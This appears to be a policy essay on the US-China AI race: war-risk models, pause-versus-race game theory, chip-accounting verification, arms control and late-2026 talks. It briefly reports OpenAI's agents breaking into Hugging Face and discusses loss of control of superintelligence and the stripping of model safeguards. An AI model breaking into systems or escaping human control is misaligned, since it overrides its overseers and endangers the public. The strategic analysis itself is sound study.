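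So the people closest to these decisions are cautious about AI, which makes them less likely to urge a president to gamble on a new AI weapon. Yet their worry about slow responses could still push them towards automation. Reiner and Shanahan add that the US government keeps AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons but increasingly uses it in the sensors and warning systems that inform that decision. Even if a president alone decides whether to launch, an AI error in those systems could mislead them.

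A hundred respondents cannot represent every official, and people who answer a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Miscalculation also depends on what Chinese commanders believe, which an American survey is unlikely to reveal.

### How AI could make mistakes less likely

AI can also give governments better information. The US National Security Agency's language software can identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. With such software, analysts can search millions of intercepted messages for the few that matter, which might include one showing that a frightening troop movement is an exercise.

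Military forces are also becoming harder to hide. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Chinese company boasted of tracking more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft in early 2026 by cross-checking ship and flight data. American officials doubted that such firms could break into stealth communications. If the company's claim is even partly true, surprise attacks will be harder to prepare, and governments can fear them less. But the same data would help an attacker find the ships.

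Better warning could matter most where real attacks are rare. Suppose a rival prepares to attack on one day in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of these preparations but raises a false alarm on one ordinary day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days it will give about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones, so leaders who acted on every alarm would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. If AI cut the rate of false alarms to one day in 10,000, about half the alarms would be real. That would be a big improvement, but it could be dangerous if leaders began to trust each alarm completely.

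Good analysis might reduce the overconfidence in the earlier example. If AI analysis led both states to put their chances of winning at 55 per cent rather than 70, their estimates would together exceed 100 per cent by only 10 points. Each state would lose 10 points by fighting, so their combined losses would outweigh that gap and both would prefer some deal to war. However, each state would give its AI different secret information, and neither could be sure that the other had accepted the result. Accurate information could also make war more likely if it confirmed that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, because doubt helps restrain preventive attacks.

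Much of the risk of war by miscalculation depends on how governments use the time that AI saves. The Cipher Brief notes that an analyst can now receive a machine's findings in seconds but may wait hours or days for other agencies to check the sources and approve a report. Officials in a crisis will want to remove that delay. They could instead use the time saved to start the checks sooner, and keep military aircraft on the ground until the checks are finished.

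## Could the rivals hold back, and could each believe the other?

Critics of a pause on superintelligence usually object that no state would find it in its own interest, because if either the United States or China paused alone, it would fall behind the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this objection with a game in which two states each choose to race or to pause. In the game, a selfish state can do better by pausing, but only if it thinks losing control of superintelligence would be very bad compared with the value of winning.

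### When does a state gain by pausing?

A state that races in this game moves faster, but if it wins it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it has built. (Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers.) A state that pauses puts safety first. It can still win, only less easily, so a pause here means a delay and not a permanent ban. Four other quantities matter:

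- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser gains as much as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- Uncertainty, σ, sets how far luck can outweigh the capability gap.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, is the harm that an uncontrolled superintelligence would do to each state. A safe win is worth 1, so a C of 4 means a loss four times as large as that gain.

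If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

which is 50 per cent when they are level. Suppose they are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. A state that races while its rival pauses then has an 82 per cent chance of winning. If catastrophe costs 4, racing alone is worth

0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4) = 0.20,

while a joint pause is worth 0.50. The same arithmetic gives a state's expected payoff in the other cases:

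| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Strategic world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Preemption |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Safe Harmony |

In Preemption, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. In Trust, each wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In Safe Harmony, each pauses no matter what the other does.

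The boundaries between these worlds come from two thresholds. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q / (1 − s) − 1,

and should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q / (1 − s) − 1.

Here s is the chance that a racer keeps control (85 per cent), q is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much racing helps. For two evenly matched states, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9.

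A fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88 per cent of even contests. Once C passes about 1.4, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from an accident. But its rival keeps racing until C passes about 3.6. Between those two values, the leader's pause gives the rival a chance to win. Above 3.6 both states pause, and they need less trust to do so than level states would. An American lead could therefore make restraint easier or harder, depending on how much Beijing fears losing control.

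The model assumes that both governments rate a catastrophe as equally bad. If two evenly matched states disagreed, with one rating it at 1 and the other at 4, the first would race whatever the second did, and the second would then race too, despite fearing catastrophe more.

Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is growing, which would make a pause more likely. They cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Their evidence about governments is weaker because it comes mostly from 2023 and 2024. It includes President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

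### RAND's two games

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, use a simpler game. Each country develops AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gains A, the other gains B, and if either accelerates, both bear a cost c. If x is the chance that a country at the normal pace beats one that accelerates, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does when

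(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, the left side is 18. With a shared cost of 10, accelerating against a cautious rival is worth 78 and joint caution is worth 70, so both countries accelerate and each ends up with 60. With a shared cost of 30, accelerating against a cautious rival is worth 58, so neither country has a reason to abandon joint caution.

In this game, however, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will always do the same, no matter how great the shared danger, because Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country creates all of the danger and a second adds none. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends on who wins, so a country that holds back alone still makes catastrophe less likely. The truth may be in between. If each careless project had an independent 15 per cent chance of causing disaster, a country that held back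 alone would lower the combined risk from about 28 per cent to 15 per cent.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race of many rounds, in which each country earns something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost is 10 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year. If each country chooses one pace and keeps to it, joint caution lasts only if it earns each of them about 0.9 a year more than breaking away would. If the chance of AGI is 50 per cent a year, the difference must be 8 a year. Restraint is therefore easiest when AGI seems far off, but governments also see the least need for it then.

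The outlook is gloomier in a second RAND model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). Cooperation between the United States and China would produce the most growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Root finds that sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes each make the rivalry worse. In Abraham and colleagues' game, by contrast, repeated play can help, because a country that breaks away can expect its rival to retaliate by accelerating permanently. Both models leave more room for cooperation when the shared dangers are large enough. In Root's model, those dangers include misuse and loss of control, and the two countries might cooperate to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

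### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts both assumptions and argues that they make racing self-defeating. A rival that sees another state about to gain such an advantage has a reason to attack. And an AI that could defeat any army could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control of it.

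Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely developers are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they think it is more likely if one system could overpower every rival's forces and AI. Such a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving its developers little time to discover that their old methods of control no longer worked. A race would also push them to spend less on finding new ones.

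Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, like Roussel's world of Trust, so even verification that is far from perfect could be enough. Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too.

But another of their examples requires much more trust. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would do the same. Katzke and Futerman could answer that the 10 per cent leaves out the risk that racing would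 start a war or destroy American democracy. But governments would have to believe in those risks too, and how much trust they need depends on guesses about all of these risks.

The risk of losing control makes this rivalry different from the nuclear one. American bombs threatened the Soviet Union far more than they threatened the United States, while an uncontrolled American superintelligence would threaten the United States as well as its rival. That shared danger gives both governments a reason to hold back. But a government that trusts its own engineers and thinks its rival's are careless could race harder instead, so that the careless side does not win.

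### Would enough wealth for everyone calm the rivals?

Superintelligence might make every country much richer without leaving rivals less to fight over. In RAND's inequality, the incentive to race depends on the difference between A and B. If new medicines and cheap energy added 500 to both countries' payoffs, A would be 600 and B 540. The difference would still be 60, so the incentive would not change. If AI instead multiplied both payoffs by ten, the difference would grow to 600 and the incentive would be ten times as strong.

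Wealth helps if it narrows the gap between winning and losing. Raising only the second country's gain from 40 to 80 cuts the left side of the inequality from 18 to 6, so even a shared cost of 10 makes joint caution stable. In the Roussel model, if the loser gets 30 per cent of what a safe winner gets, two evenly matched states can sustain a joint pause once C passes about 0.8 instead of 1.6.

The loser would also have to believe that its share would last. The winner could cut off access to its AI at any time, though it could not take back a vaccine formula it had published. A government that fears being overthrown may care little about growth, especially if its rival can turn the same growth into weapons.

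### Which promises could a rival believe?

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem. American intentions could also change, through an election or because such power changed the people who held it.

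Simply paying a large cost to show good faith would not work. A government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more than a peaceful one by avoiding a preventive war, so it would be willing to pay at least as much. The cost has to fall on a state that breaks its promise, or the state has to make breaking it physically difficult. Patell and Guest consider measures of both kinds, along with some that mainly provide information:

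| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Officials' aims become clearer over time | Talk is cheap and easy to fake |
| Training AI models to respect other states' sovereignty | The models would refuse to help dominate a rival | Such training sometimes fails, and developers could reverse it |
| Hardware that limits what AI can do | Some dangerous abilities would be out of reach | It may take several years to develop and could block useful research |
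| Leaders with a record of restraint | Their past conduct is evidence of their aims | People change, and they leave office |
| More oversight of secret AI weapons | Members of Congress could object to misuse | The new rules might suggest that such weapons are close |
| Stronger congressional control over war | A president could not easily strike alone | A short automated attack might escape the legal definition of war |
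| Assets in escrow, such as chips in a third country | The United States would lose them if it broke its word | The stake might be too small, or the United States might seize it back |
| "Active shields", weapons that work only in defence | The United States could not use them to start a war | They would have to replace much of the arsenal and be hard to fool |
| Automatic shutdown of key assets after an American first strike | Aggression would bring its own punishment | A false signal could cripple the country |

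Patell and Guest call the last three speculative and far outside what Washington would now consider. For escrow, they suggest keeping AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked. However, if an American government valued dominance at 1,000 and the chips at 300, the threat of losing the chips would not deter it.

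None of these measures would be likely to fully reassure rivals who were certain that the United States wanted to crush them and would soon be able to. In practice, they would be unsure of both. In the earlier calculation, a government that saw a 50 per cent chance of a dominant rival overthrowing it would attack even at a 7 per cent risk of nuclear war. If reassurance lowered its estimate to 20 per cent, it would accept a risk of only about 3 per cent. Partial reassurance might therefore be enough to prevent an attack, even if the government were still afraid.

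Reassurance might not have to last for ever either. A rival that expects to catch up within five years needs only a promise that will hold for five years. As in Ikenberry's theory, an American government that expected its lead to be temporary would also have more reason to keep its word.

Private companies develop the best American AI, but Patell and Guest focus on the government, partly because of how foreigners see those companies. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

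Some Americans would object to reassuring an adversary at all. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be doing it for its own safety, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. A better objection is that a rival might exploit the offer by demanding more and more commitments in return for staying calm. Patell and Guest acknowledge this problem and leave it for future research.

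### What could inspectors learn by counting chips?

A promise to pause would be easier to believe if each state could check the other's computers. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Brundage suggests accounting for computing power. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could track where the chips go. Each chip can do only so many calculations a second, so inspectors would compare how much computing a country's chips could have done with records of what they did. Brundage calls the computing power that inspectors cannot account for "dark compute", and an agreement would keep it below an acceptable level.

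Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and can account for 97 per cent of them, so 30,000 are unexplained. If training a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips three months, the unexplained chips would need ten months, which gives inspectors some time to find them. But if researchers discovered an algorithm that needed only a fifth as much computation, which inspectors could not detect by counting chips, the same 30,000 chips could train the model in two months.

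The inspectors would also need a reliable starting figure. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's stock, for example, could be wrong by a factor of ten. Governments would probably have to limit inspections to the most advanced AI because, according to Brundage, nobody could check the huge number of smaller systems.

Checking the AI itself would be harder still. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply remove many of the safeguards that its developers trained into it. An inspector would have to establish that the model was safe when inspected and that nobody had altered it afterwards. Even a perfect inspection of every model would miss weapons that an earlier model had helped to design.

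If inspectors did catch a violation, other states would need a way to respond. Brundage suggests a graded series of penalties, from withholding new chips to switching off existing ones remotely and imposing trade embargoes. In extreme cases, a coalition could threaten force. He distinguishes this from a preventive attack because the states would have agreed on the rules beforehand. Agreed rules are an improvement on guessing what a rival will tolerate. But if American companies supplied the chips and the American government controlled the switch, China would probably see the system as another way for the United States to control it.

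### Why ordinary arms control fits AI badly

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume as Brundage, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, so a state can hide a military project inside a civilian one, and inspectors have to look closely. But AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close look could reveal business secrets and military weaknesses that a rival could exploit.

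A satellite can photograph a missile silo without revealing much else about the country. But to tell whether a data centre is being used to plan deliveries or coordinate a drone swarm, an inspector might need to see its algorithms, its training data and where its owner uses the results. A state may reasonably prefer an arms race to revealing that much.

Katzke and Futerman agree that this rules out a treaty covering all AI, but think superintelligence might be an exception. Building it would require enormous new data centres that satellites can see, and the economy cannot depend on something nobody has built yet. States could also keep military computers out of the buildings that inspectors would visit. This argument was stronger in 2024, when they made it. AI agents now do much of the work of designing new AI, and companies sell closely related systems to ordinary customers, so inspectors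 would find it harder to distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from normal business. Katzke and Futerman also note that their case would weaken if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

Vaynman and Volpe instead propose "AI cartels", in which the leading states and companies would agree on standards for putting AI into weapons. Military systems might have to use distinctive hardware or safety procedures, for example, so that others could recognise them. Companies might join to gain access to profitable markets and government resources. The leading powers would benefit too, because each could more easily see what the others were building.

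This could reduce suspicion about particular weapons, and states could begin without a global treaty. It would do less about superintelligence itself, because a general-purpose model could become dangerous before anyone put it into a weapon, and its owner could remove a marker that was there only to comply with an agreement.

Fearon sees a narrower area of common interest. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the United States and China might both want to stop AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons. But he expects AI's use for this purpose to be much harder to police than the spread of nuclear weapons, because the same tools would be valuable to medical researchers worldwide.

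### If neither side slows down

Some strategists assume that the race will continue and ask how to keep it from becoming a war. Karl Mueller, also in Kreps and colleagues' volume, describes three kinds of strategy for preventing an attack on AI projects. A state can make an attack unlikely to succeed (denial), threaten punishment, or reassure its rival so that leaving the AI alone looks better than attacking.

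Denial includes spare data centres, hidden sites and stronger defences. The defender has to pay for these in advance, and the attacker can look for gaps in them. They may also fail to deter very cheap attacks, because a hacking attempt that costs almost nothing and carries no penalty may be worth making even with a tiny chance of success.

Punishment requires less preparation, because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. But a threat to hit only the attacker's own AI may be too weak, because a state that is losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its weaker AI industry to damage the leader's. A threat of larger retaliation is harder to believe if the attack is small, and it won't deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous.

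To reassure a rival, a state could offer joint research, more openness or even deliberate vulnerability. Mueller warns that foreign governments judge by actions more than words and focus mostly on whatever fits their existing suspicions. Rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour.

A government cannot fully pursue all three, since it cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed in order to reassure its rival. But some measures, such as spare capacity and a better ability to trace cyberattacks, cause little conflict between these aims because they threaten nobody.

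In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines denial and reassurance in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would prepare its whole society to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents, for example by protecting power grids and training people to keep essential services running. Mazarr thinks Mutual Assured AI Malfunction gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear deterrence worked by ensuring that neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, while sabotage requires both sides to be constantly ready to strike first.

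Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also relies on resilience, but adds new ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The United States would try to avoid disaster however AI developed and to keep its later options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Washington could start on much of this alone, whereas Mazarr's promises would need Beijing to respond.

Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving in many small, uneven steps, so that no single advance threatens to give one state complete dominance. In early 2026 he expected serious accidents and misuse, possibly within months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, which fits his picture of accumulating dangers. But the automation of AI research makes a sudden jump easier to imagine than his argument allows, and resilience would do little to reassure a state left behind by such a jump. Mazarr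 accepts that a single, obvious threshold could change governments' calculations.

### Talks in late 2026

Mueller advises the state in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war, and to keep talking to its rival. Talking has been easier than avoiding exaggeration. Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and Trump went to the summit in Shenzhen in November. Patell and Guest value such repeated contact because a government's aims can change, making its old assurances unreliable. But Trump's boast in Shenzhen about American superintelligence is unlikely to have reassured a Chinese official who already feared American dominance.

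On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and accidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

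A government can report an accident without revealing where all its chips are, so parts of the compact avoid the worst of Vaynman and Volpe's problem. Such reports could also help the less frightened government take loss of control more seriously, which matters a lot in the Roussel model. But they would not stop anyone from racing, and 2027 may be late if Burnham is right about how close self-improving AI is.

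The companies have also made proposals. On the same day as Burnham's appeal, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

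Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but criticised the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. A company could then build a more dangerous model without crossing the agreed limit. Rivals would also have to test each other's unreleased models, which their owners most want to keep secret.

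In September, two American companies appealed for a slower pace of AI development, but they cannot bind Chinese laboratories, and neither government welcomed the appeal. Washington fears that a slowdown would let China catch up, while Beijing seems to suspect that it would keep the United States ahead.
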